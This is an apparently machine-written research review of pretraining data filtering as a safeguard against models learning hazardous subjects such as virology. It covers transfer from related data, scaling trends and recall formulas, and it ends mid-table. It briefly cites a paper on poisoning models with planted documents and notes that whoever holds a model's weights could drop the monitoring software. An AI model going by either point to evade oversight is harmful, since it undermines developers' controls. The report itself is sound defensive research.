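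Adding 100 million tokens in other languages gave the best results, helping about as much as 330,000 more tokens of the target language, or one for every 300 added. Adding 10 million tokens made essentially no difference, and adding 1 billion was no better than adding 100 million. When the target language already had 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages did as much harm as deleting 63% of the target text, probably because the small models ran out of capacity. Similarity in grammar predicted the gains better than shared vocabulary did.

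Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied models with up to 8 billion parameters in 774 experiments. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. In place of the target language's tokens, it uses a count of effective tokens:

effective tokens = target tokens + Σ (weight of language *i* × its tokens) + general weight × all other tokens

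A weight of 0.01 would mean that 100 tokens of another language help as much as one token of the target. The full formula also discounts repeated text. The law explained 82% of the variation in loss for new mixtures of languages when three languages had their own weights, and 66% when it used only the general weight. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also predicts a language's loss from the total help it receives from others, and the fit was very close for English, French, German and Korean.

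Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can use 32% less text in each without raising the loss, as long as the model is 1.4 times as large. Chang and colleagues' best result is similar: the benefit equals having 33% more text, so the model needs 25% less. If related subjects helped a model learn a filtered subject by the same amount, 10 million leftover tokens would be as useful as about 13 million, and raising the filter's recall from 99% to 99.25% would cancel the benefit.

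That reassuring result may not hold for a commercial model, which trains on trillions of tokens of neighbouring text. The weights can't be extended that far. At one token for every 300, a corpus of 10 trillion English tokens would count as 33 billion tokens of Hungarian, yet no amount of English teaches a model Hungarian vocabulary. A developer also can't guess the weights from transfer in the opposite direction. Longpre and colleagues found that how much one language helps another is generally a poor guide to how much the second helps the first, unless the two share a script and family.

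### Skills that carry over without stray words

GPT-2 seems to have learned much of its French from phrases with translations beside them. Once a model knows both languages, a skill can apparently pass from one to the other without such phrases. In *The Impact of Incidental Multilingual Text on Cross-Lingual Transfer in Monolingual Retrieval*, Liu, Xu and colleagues started from a multilingual version of BERT and trained it to find passages relevant to a question. They trained it in one of 14 languages and tested it in Persian, Hindi or Bengali. They then repeated the experiment after deleting words in a foreign script, such as an English name in a Russian article, from both the training and test data.

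The paper reports no significant drop for 38 of 41 language pairs. Its results table contains only 38 comparisons, three of them with significant drops, so the correct figure is probably 35 of 38. The conclusion holds either way, because even the worst pair kept about 90% of its score. Scores tended to fall further when more of the training questions and passages had contained foreign words.

The study can't show that a model would learn Persian without stray Persian words, because multilingual BERT had already learned all these languages from unfiltered pretraining data. The skill of matching questions to passages is what carried over. Similarly, a model that learns to read technical papers on permitted subjects could probably apply that skill to whatever it knows about a filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did something similar when they answered questions about hazardous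 abstracts included in the prompt.

### Piecing together an unstated fact

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337", which was Paris, and other cities. Those cities were all at least 2,000 km from Paris, so that no single distance would reveal the answer. They did the same for four other hidden cities, with 5,045 training examples for each.

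They then asked the model which city each name stood for. It saw no distances at this stage and could not reason in writing, but it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about the city. When asked what people eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the correct dish a 57% probability.

In another task, the models trained on individual coin flips and had to judge how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples. Their answers were often wrong, but for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the right coin. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were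 tested on.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, since it would require much more complex inferences. The hints in their experiments were also plentiful and uniform, while real ones would be scattered among unrelated documents. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but much of the later work concerns what they infer about their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices could report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that was trained on 19th-century bird names and began to behave as if it were from the 19th century in other ways too. Models clearly draw broad conclusions from narrow evidence, but in these examples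 they didn't infer scientific facts that were missing from their training data.

A more basic reason for caution about the Paris result is that GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, and the distances only had to link a new name to that knowledge. A good filter would remove the equivalent knowledge as well. The models also identified functions they had probably rarely seen, such as adding 883 to a number, but they already knew how to add. Some facts can't be inferred from others however well a model reasons, such as the random birth dates in Gu and colleagues' biographies. A filter should therefore work better against arbitrary details, such as a figure that someone had to find by experiment, than against a mechanism that follows from ordinary biology.

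A model can also work out missing knowledge by reasoning when it is asked a question. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made models forget well-known computer science algorithms, then asked them to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and tended to succeed on algorithms with a simple structure or central idea. This kind of forgetting is often incomplete, so Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as an approximate upper bound on what these models could truly reinvent. A model that reasons better would presumably recover more from the same filtered training data, so a filter could become less effective even if it let through no more text.

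### Protein models that never trained on viruses

The best test of near-perfect recall uses proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used a database that records which organism each protein came from, so they could remove viral proteins by label instead of using a classifier to predict which proteins were viral.

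The researchers built four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans. The second removed those from families that infect any eukaryote, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the third removed those from all viruses. The widest also removed close relatives of viral proteins, meaning non-viral proteins at least 30% identical to a viral one over most of their length. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. For the largest models, they used only the two widest filters.

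The table shows how much the two widest filters increased loss on viral proteins, in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The last column shows the change in how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in these proteins, measured by rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

| Parameters | Extra loss, all viruses removed | Extra loss, close relatives removed too | Change in mutation score, all viruses removed |
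|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

Filtering hardly affected the smallest models, which learned little about viruses even from the full data. But going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the mutation score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by only 0.071 for the model trained with all viruses removed but their relatives left in. The filtered model's gain was 36% as large, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, it gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

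After training on neither viruses nor their close relatives, the largest model scored 0.141 on 18 sets of viral measurements that the researchers had set aside for a later experiment. The unfiltered model scored about 0.257, which is fairly weak. The filtered model therefore learned more than half of that skill from other proteins.

How well the models could still predict the properties of viral proteins depended on the task. At the two largest model sizes, filtering hurt predictions of a virus's fitness, such as how well it replicates, more than predictions of protein stability. Stability probably depends more on physical rules that apply to all proteins, but the main benchmark had only six sets of stability measurements for viruses. In a third test, the models had to identify which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Removing all viruses from the training data reduced precision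 on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, while precision on non-viral proteins rose slightly.

The damage also varied greatly between virus families. In the largest model trained with all viruses removed, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the extra loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The model's mutation score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, and at the two largest model sizes, families that it predicted well tended to lose more. The small drop for influenza may therefore mean that there was little skill to remove, and it doesn't show that the model inferred influenza from other proteins.

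The models learned little about one virus family from the others. When the two narrower filters removed only some families, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly at those families and hardly changed on the rest. The remaining families must have helped little with the removed ones, since they did not make up for the loss. This resembles the result from languages, where text in closely related languages helps but text in the target language helps far more.

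Fine-tuning on permitted data restored some of the skill. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model trained with the widest filter and fine-tuned it on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its score on the 18 viral sets rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had an effect. But a user could recover much of the absolute skill without any viral data.

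Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored the rest of the lost performance, bringing the average back to the unfiltered level on both loss and mutations. For anyone who had the missing sequences, this cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

The study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped after 150,000 steps, whereas the original models of this design were trained for 500,000. The filtered models were still falling further behind on viral loss when training ended, so the effect of filtering might have been larger with a full training run.

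### Removing biology's neighbours from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues made a similar comparison with text. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens) and used Wikipedia's own classifier to put each article in one category. A weak filter removed only biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

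The strict filter left the model worse at predicting biology than the weak one did, so the model had been learning some biology from the related articles. Relearning biology also took slightly more text after the strict filter. But the strict filter disproportionately harmed the model's predictions of the related subjects. For any given loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science, the weak filter suppressed biology more. Both filters slightly improved the model's predictions of culture, geography and history, because those subjects made up more of its training.

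The filtered subject also helped the model learn related ones. The weak filter removed no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or earth science, yet the model was worse at those subjects than one trained on all of Wikipedia. A developer who filters out a subject should expect the model to be somewhat worse at related subjects, even if the filter removes none of their articles.

It isn't clear how much of the strict filter's advantage came from reducing transfer. An article on a disease may be labelled as medicine and still contain several paragraphs of biology. Removing it removes both leftover biology and related knowledge, so the strict filter also had higher passage-level recall. The protein experiment mostly avoids this problem, because a protein sequence doesn't contain paragraphs about something else.

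The team's removable-parameter method kept the medical, chemical and environmental articles in training, but the finished model was worse at biology than models trained with either filter. Its loss on the related subjects fell between the losses of the two filtered models. Much of what those articles taught about biology could therefore be separated from the rest of their content, which suggests that some of it was biology in articles labeled as other subjects. The method also slowed learning, which was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the computation.

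### What a wider filter buys

The protein study gives the clearest figures for widening a filter, here for models with 650 million parameters:

| What the filter removed | Share of training sequences | Extra loss on viral proteins | Change in precision on folding contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families that infect humans | 0.11% | 0.102 | −0.4 |
| All viruses | 0.88% | 0.125 | −1.7 |
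| All viruses and close relatives | 4.77% | 0.161 | −3.6 |

The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the extra loss by a factor of only 1.6. Its effect on folding was about nine times as large, so a developer who looked only at loss would underestimate the wider filter's effect. Widening the filter also mattered more in larger models. Removing the close relatives added almost nothing to the loss of the two smallest models, but it increased the extra loss by half at 3 billion parameters.

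This filtering barely changed the average loss on non-viral proteins, which stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size. But the model could still have become worse on the removed relatives' own families with little change in the average. If those families made up about 4% of the non-viral test proteins, a 0.15-nat rise in their loss would have raised the average by only 0.006 nats.

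Removing related subjects is likely to do more damage in text, because the subjects closest to hazardous biology include medicine and ordinary virology, which are among the things people most want a scientific model to know. The strict Wikipedia filter damaged this kind of knowledge, and Jerry Wei objected to broad filtering for the same reason.

Widening the filter to cover related subjects is most useful when it already catches nearly all of the target domain, because related text then supplies a larger part of what the model can still learn. If the filter misses a lot, catching more of the target text will usually remove more competence and do less harm. The choice also depends on what the developer wants to withhold from the model. Removing related subjects does little to hide an arbitrary fact, except by catching stray copies of it. It does more to weaken a general understanding of how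 viruses work, but a filter wide enough to remove that understanding would also remove much of biology.

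## Whether larger models need less leftover text

The evidence on whether larger models need less leftover text seems to conflict. Large filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size in the target domain than small ones do. But larger models learn more from each example, so they might learn more from the same leftover text.

### Where a 7,000-fold slowdown comes from

To compare the effect of their medical filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford express it as a compute slowdown:

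slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

To find the second quantity, they plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against training computation on logarithmic axes, joined the points with straight lines, and read off the computation at which the line reached the filtered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 when they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and about 30 when they filtered whole documents. Both kinds of filtering had smaller effects on smaller models.

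The amount of training text in this experiment grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with only 22 million. The smallest model compared had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure may depend on extrapolating beyond the measured points.

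The slowdown grows because extra computation lowers medical loss less in the filtered models. Suppose that the unfiltered loss is *a* × C^(−b) and the filtered loss is *a′* × C^(−b′), where *C* is computation. Finding the computation at which the two losses match gives:

slowdown = (a′ ÷ a)^(1/b) × C^(1 − b′/b)

If *b′* is smaller than *b*, the slowdown keeps rising with computation, but the filtered model's loss also keeps falling as long as *b′* is above zero.

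Loss probably exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because a model gives very low probabilities to terms it was never trained to predict. This happened with the Spanish tokens in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss makes one version of their filter look more effective than it is for this reason.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) give an example of how quickly this kind of deficit can disappear. They trained a model on molecules written in SMILES, a notation that uses a digit to mark where a ring of atoms closes. The ring-closing digits stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them, and it gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004. After two training steps that included predicting those digits, the probability was 0.36. Token filtering must have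 removed some real medical knowledge, though, because the filtered models also scored around chance on medical exams.

### The same trend up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues found that the gap also widened across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size on web pages, code and general papers, plus small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained a second model of each size without the last three collections. Their measure is a compute ratio, where 0.6 on a subject would mean that the filtered model predicts text on that subject as well as the unfiltered model did after 60% of its training.

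The ratio for the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while the filtered and unfiltered models stayed close on everything else. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can get from other text. Larger models also learn more that is specific to the subject, which requires the removed text. On this account, the gap widens because the unfiltered model improves more, even if the filtered model doesn't get worse.

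The team also fine-tuned the filtered models on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject. In larger models, this restored less of the performance they lacked relative to the unfiltered model. But the larger unfiltered models had also trained on more text per subject, from about 2.4 million tokens for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest. The fine-tuning text was therefore about a fifth of that amount for the smallest model and a five-hundredth for the largest.

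In a separate experiment with a 400-million-parameter model, the researchers hid the labels on half the text, so the filter missed half of each subject, or about 10 million tokens. The compute ratio was 0.85, so the leftover text closed most of the gap in loss.

Neither study kept the amount of leftover text constant while changing model size. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so a filter with the same recall left about 30 times as much medical text. Roland and colleagues removed whole collections but did not count passages on the same subjects left in the web pages. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

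### Larger models learn more from rare and messy text

Gu and colleagues found that a model ten times as large can learn facts roughly 14 times as rare, which suggests that a filter should have less effect on larger models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the number of planted documents needed to poison a model was nearly constant for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which suggests the same.

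Larger models can also learn from text that seems worthless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with training on what was left after each of five quality filters. One filter kept only English pages, which made up 28% of the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, learned more from most of the filtered versions than from the full text. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the full text after many passes through it, even though the tests were in English.

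The researchers then added web pages, each with its words in random order. This made the smallest model worse but improved the 330-million-parameter model, even when the shuffled pages outnumbered the normal text several times over. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the larger model could still learn which words belong together. In a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris", for example, "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other.

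The experiment tested quality filters and measured general loss, so it doesn't show that a model can learn virology from fragments. But much of what a subject filter misses is probably fragments and badly formatted pages, and a developer can't assume that a large model will learn nothing from them. The result also gives developers a reason to relax their quality filters as they use more computation, which would leave more messy text for the hazard filter to sort.

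### A wider gap can hide growing competence

The two sets of findings are compatible if a filtered model improves with size but an unfiltered one improves faster. In this table, which uses invented numbers for illustration, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the unfiltered model's loss in the target domain by 0.4 and the filtered model's by 0.2.

| Computation | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Gap | Slowdown |
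|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 100 |

The filter looks about 30 times as effective in the last row as in the first, even though the filtered model is also better at the subject there than in any earlier row. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a loss of 3.7. The unfiltered model reaches that level with about 6 units of computation and the filtered one with about 316. The filter raises the computation needed by a factof of 56 but does not stop the model from becoming dangerous.

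Marosi and Antal found this pattern in real models. They trained models on web text after removing one subject, with the other two partly filtered, and tested how often each model correctly predicted tokens that require knowledge of the removed subject:

| Removed subject | Parameters | Filtered | Unfiltered | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 20 million | 21.7% | 32.4% | 10.7 |
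| Astronomy | 300 million | 33.4% | 45.9% | 12.5 |
| Rust (a programming language) | 20 million | 38.8% | 58.9% | 20.1 |
| Rust | 300 million | 45.3% | 69.9% | 24.6 |
| Chinese | 20 million | 26.7% | 33.0% | 6.3 |
| Chinese | 300 million | 34.1% | 42.7% | 8.6 |

Filtered models improved with size in all three subjects, but the gap between them and unfiltered models widened. In astronomy and Chinese, the large filtered model did better than the small unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models also improved on viral mutations, but less than their unfiltered ones.

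Marosi and Antal studied the reason in chess, where they could control exactly how many examples of a skill the model trained to predict. The skill was getting the king out of check. They kept every move in the text but let the model learn to predict only a share *f* of the replies to check. For models that were equally good at the rest of chess, the odds of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king in danger closely followed:

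odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) is for a model trained on all the replies and odds(0) is for one trained on none. As the models improved at the rest of chess, odds(1) grew fivefold and odds(0) grew by half. The gap between them widened, but both terms of the equation increased. The first term, which is the contribution of the remaining examples, grows in proportion to the skill of the unfiltered model, so a filter with the same recall would leave a better model with more competence in the filtered domain.

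The equation also worked well for a 7-billion-parameter model learning the capitals of countries. It was less accurate for several other skills unless the researchers fitted extra parameters.

### Better training may matter more than size

A model that has learned a lot from other text can need little text about the missing subject. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3.9 billion tokens, after filtering out about 97% of the Rust code, which left 259,000 tokens of Rust. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. The Rust functions it wrote compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Few of either model's attempts passed the tests (3.8% for the filtered model and 7.3% for the unfiltered one). The filtered model had probably learned much of this from other programming languages.

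The researchers then continued training on unfiltered text, in which about one token in 450 was Rust. After roughly 21,000 more Rust tokens, the model had closed half the gap in accuracy. By then it had trained on about 280,000 Rust tokens in total, while the unfiltered model had needed about 1 million to reach the same accuracy. Its ability to write code recovered much more slowly. Only 20% of its code compiled after about 280,000 additional Rust tokens, and 37% did after 1.1 million.

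The experiment on capitals tested whether such savings are specific to the missing subject. Marosi and Antal left the capitals in the text but did not train the model to predict them until later. Near the end of its training, the model reached a modest level of accuracy with less than 2% of the text an ordinary model had needed from the start. A copy saved earlier in training needed 11% or 12%. Learning a scrambled list that assigned capitals to the wrong countries took 12 times as much text as learning the correct one. The model was therefore prepared for the true facts in particular, perhaps partly because it had already read them as context.

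Size alone had a less consistent effect. When chess models trained from scratch on every reply to check, a 64-million-parameter model needed 110 million tokens to learn the skill, and a 9.7-million-parameter model needed 118 million. The models trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese typically closed half the gap with about 5% of the subject text needed when training from scratch. This percentage showed no clear trend between 20 million and 300 million parameters. However, half the gap was a harder target for the larger models because their unfiltered counterparts were more accurate.

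In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to relearn medicine. They may still have needed more text, because their original training used much more computation. The clearest evidence is that models need less text on a subject once they have learned more from text on other subjects. Larger models have usually learned more, because developers train them on more text and they learn more from it.

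### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become less effective again beyond some model size, so that a plot of its effect would be U-shaped. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples, either ones the filter missed or ones the model found with a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

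Their own tests went up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues' tests went up to 5 billion. Marosi and Antal reached 7 billion, but their table of removed subjects compares sizes only up to 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues' models all had 6.9 billion parameters, so their results can't show a trend with size. The gap had not begun to close in any of these experiments. But the largest commercial models are surely much bigger, and Roland and colleagues warn that the trend may not continue at that scale.

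The gap in exam scores between filtered and unfiltered models could close without any sudden change in how models learn. An unfiltered model can't score above 100%, so once it gets close, a filtered model that is still improving will start to catch up. Scores could also rise abruptly if making a model larger takes it past Gu and colleagues' critical share for many leftover facts at once.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help after a reversal, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give monitoring software more text in which to spot the attempt. That protection depends on the developer running the model, since someone with a copy of the weights could leave out the monitor.

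### Thresholds from older models

Thresholds measured on older models may be too high for current ones. GPT-2, trained in 2019 on 40 GB of text, learned some French from about 3 million tokens. Developers now train models of similar size on far more text and with better methods, so those models know more even without any leftover French. If Marosi and Antal's results carry over to languages, such a model should need less French than GPT-2 did to translate equally well. None of these studies ran that comparison, and how much less it would need is unknown.

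Training repeatedly on the same text could lower the threshold further. Mohri and colleagues adjusted their training settings so that models could keep learning over many passes, and the largest models gained the most from the messy pages. If a filter leaves 1 million tokens, a model that trains on them ten times may therefore become more competent than one that trains on them once. But newer models don't always need less text. Qorib and colleagues' 2025 model could barely translate after training on more than 200 million tokens of Chinese, so a developer can't just reduce GPT-2's figure by a fixed factor for each year of progress.

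## Calculating the recall a filter needs

A developer who has settled on a competence threshold can work backwards to the recall the filter needs. The model must train on less leftover text than the threshold:

N × p × (1 − recall) × e ≤ T

*N* is the number of tokens in the corpus, *p* is the prevalence of the target domain, *e* is the number of times the model trains on the corpus, and *T* is the competence threshold in tokens. Solving for recall gives:

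recall ≥ 1 − T ÷ (N × p × e)

The last term is the permitted miss rate, the largest share of the target domain that the filter can miss. Nobody has measured *T* for a hazardous subject, so the thresholds below come from languages. Every recall target is therefore an estimate that assumes models learn hazardous subjects as they learn languages, and it could be wrong by a large factor.

Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which fits the "more than 10 trillion" that OpenAI and Anthropic report, and a model that trains on it once. If 0.001% of the corpus belongs to the target domain, that is 150 million tokens. GPT-2 learned some French from about 3 million tokens. With that as the threshold, the filter needs a recall of:

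1 − 3 million ÷ 150 million = 98%

The rest of the calculations use this as their baseline. The table also gives targets for a more common domain and for a threshold of 300,000 tokens. The lower threshold is a guess, in case newer models need less text than GPT-2 did.

| Prevalence | Target-domain tokens in the corpus | Recall needed if T is 3 million | Recall needed if T is 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
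| 0.001% | 150 million | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 99.98% |

A filter with 98% recall on a domain that makes up 0.01% of the training data would leave 30 million tokens from that domain, ten times the amount of French that GPT-2 trained on.

The recall calculation has to include everything the model trains on, even text the developer never filtered. Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter after 40% of training made their filter about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown. In the formula, even a perfect filter that starts at that point has a recall of only 60%. A developer aiming for 99.8% recall could leave no more than 0.2% of the target domain unfiltered, even if the filter made no mistakes on the rest.

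### Training on the same text more than once

If the model trains on the whole corpus four times, the filter can miss only 0.5% of the domain's text, down from 2% in the baseline, so it needs a recall of 99.5%. This assumes the model learns as much from a repeated token as from a new one.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested that assumption on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. They trained the models on web text for up to 16 passes, then worked out how much new text would have given the same loss. If a repeated token is worth *v* new ones on average, the number of passes to put in the formula is:

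e = 1 + v × (passes − 1)

In the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new ones. Its average value then fell with every further pass, fastest in models that trained on little text for their size. By the eighth pass, a repeated token had zero or negative value in models with 5 training tokens per parameter, but was still worth about 0.65 of a new one in models with 300.

At 300 tokens per parameter, four passes should therefore count as between 3.0 and 3.7. The baseline target becomes 99.3% to 99.5%, so the correction hardly matters.

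Leftover text matters more when a model trains on it many times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained four times on 44 billion tokens, ended with only 0.5% higher loss than one trained once on 178 billion. Meaningful gains continued up to about 16 passes. But *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that the useful number of passes was lower for specialised text mixed with web pages. Loss on mathematics was lowest after about five repetitions, and loss on code, Wikipedia and medical text was lowest after fewer. Further repetition made the models worse at predicting new text in the same domain.

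The smallest collection that Li and colleagues repeated made up 2.5% of the training text, far more than a good filter would leave. They found that the best number of repetitions hardly depended on the collection's size, but *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that smaller collections of French, Swahili or mathematics are worth repeating more often. If that holds for tiny amounts, a model could keep learning from leftover text for longer than the medical result suggests. These experiments also measured loss on new text, not whether a model could recall facts from the repeated pages.

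Developers have good reasons to repeat text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can beat one pass over a dataset ten times as large. They also got better results by choosing how often each document appears. A developer who repeats some documents more than others should set *e* to the average number of passes over the leftover text. The average for the whole corpus will be too low if most of the leftover text is in scientific papers and the developer repeats papers more than other pages.

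The threshold of 3 million tokens counts each French passage in GPT-2's data once. If GPT-2 trained on its corpus five times, the threshold could be as high as 15 million tokens, and the baseline target would fall to 90%. Combining a threshold that ignores repetition with a value of *e* that includes it makes the target too strict.

### Allowing for related subjects and the kind of text

A model also learns something about the target domain from related subjects. If it learns as much from them as it would from *R* tokens of direct text, it needs only *T* − *R* tokens of leftover text to reach the threshold. With *R* at 2 million, the recall needed in the baseline case rises from 98% to 99.3%. If *R* is larger than *T*, no recall is high enough, because the model would reach the threshold even with a perfect filter. The developer would then have to remove related subjects too, or use another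 safeguard.

The 2 million figure is only an illustration. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, other languages helped at most about as much as 330,000 tokens of the target language, which would raise the baseline target to only 98.2%. GPT-2 already knew English when it learned French from 3 million tokens, so the 3 million threshold already includes some transfer from English. *R* should therefore count only the help that a newer model gets beyond what GPT-2 had.

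Related knowledge may also make every leftover token more useful, in which case transfer should divide the threshold rather than subtract from it. Marosi and Antal's models, after training without a subject, typically closed half the gap with about 5% of the text they would have needed from scratch. Cutting the 3-million-token threshold to 5% gives 150,000 tokens and a recall target of 99.9%. Under this model, some recall below 100% is always enough, though it may be impossible to build a filter that reaches it.

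Some leftover text also teaches more per token than the text behind the threshold. Adding a weight *w* for this gives the full formula:

recall ≥ 1 − (T − R) ÷ (N × p × e × w)

Gu and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia biographies gives a rough idea of how large *w* can be. When they added short entries amounting to a tenth of the original tokens, and kept the total share of biographical text the same, each fact appeared about twice as often. For that to happen, a token in the short entries must state those facts about 12 times as often as a token in the full biographies:

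(1 + 0.1 × 12) ÷ 1.1 = 2

A weight of about 10 is therefore plausible for a bare table of facts, but few leftover pages will be bare tables. If a tenth of the leftover tokens have a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1, the average is 1.9, and the baseline target becomes 98.9%.

The weight can also be below 1, because text missed by a hazardous-biology filter is probably less instructive than the French text in GPT-2's training data. A weight of 0.1 would lower the target recall to 80%.

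Modest adjustments have a large combined effect because they multiply. With four full passes, an *R* of 2 million and a weight of 1.9, the permitted miss rate falls from 2% to about 0.09%, so the filter needs a recall of 99.91%.

### If the threshold is a share of the training text

So far *T* has been a fixed number of tokens. Under that assumption, doubling the corpus to 30 trillion tokens halves the permitted miss rate and raises the baseline recall target from 98% to 99%. Shilov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They reason that if the number of documents that matters stays constant, larger models need more accurate classifiers.

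If a model instead learns the domain only when it exceeds a share *s* of the training text, the formula is simpler:

recall ≥ 1 − s ÷ p

The recall a filter needs depends on the size of the model, because model size changes *s*. It doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, or on the number of passes if the developer repeats everything equally.

French made up 0.025% of GPT-2's training text. A domain that makes up 0.01% of the text is below that share, so a developer training a model like GPT-2 would not need a filter. The exponent of 1.15 that Gu and colleagues measured gives a rough correction for larger models. A model with 150 billion parameters is 100 times as large as GPT-2, so its threshold share would be about 1/200 as large, or 0.000125%. The table compares the results for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

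| Prevalence | Recall needed with a threshold of 3 million tokens | Recall needed with a threshold share, 150 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 98% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

The two methods would agree for a model with about 740 billion parameters. For larger models, the threshold share would require a better filter than the other method would. This is a long extrapolation from Gu and colleagues' measurements of how small models memorise individual facts, and it may not hold for large models learning a language or a science.

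Starting from a filter that worked avoids the analogy with languages. Suppose a developer with 15 trillion tokens wants to leave no more hazardous text than O'Brien and colleagues' word list did. That list missed about 2% of the labelled hazardous documents, and the new corpus is 30 times as large as the one in their first stage of training:

permitted miss rate = 2% ÷ 30 ≈ 0.07%

The new filter needs a recall of 99.93%. Prevalence cancels out as long as it is the same in both corpora, which removes one of the least certain inputs. If the threshold were a share of the corpus, a recall of 98% would still be enough for a model of the same size. For a model ten times as large, the permitted miss rate would fall by a factor of about 14, raising the required recall to 99.86%.

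These targets should be enough, but a worse filter might also have worked. If the word list's true recall on web pages was only 90%, the models stayed near chance with five times as much leftover text as assumed, and the target for 15 trillion tokens would fall from 99.93% to 99.67%.

### How common the target domain is

Published prevalence figures cover broader subjects than a developer would usually want to remove. The last column of the table applies the 3-million-token threshold to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

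| Domain and corpus | Estimated prevalence | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
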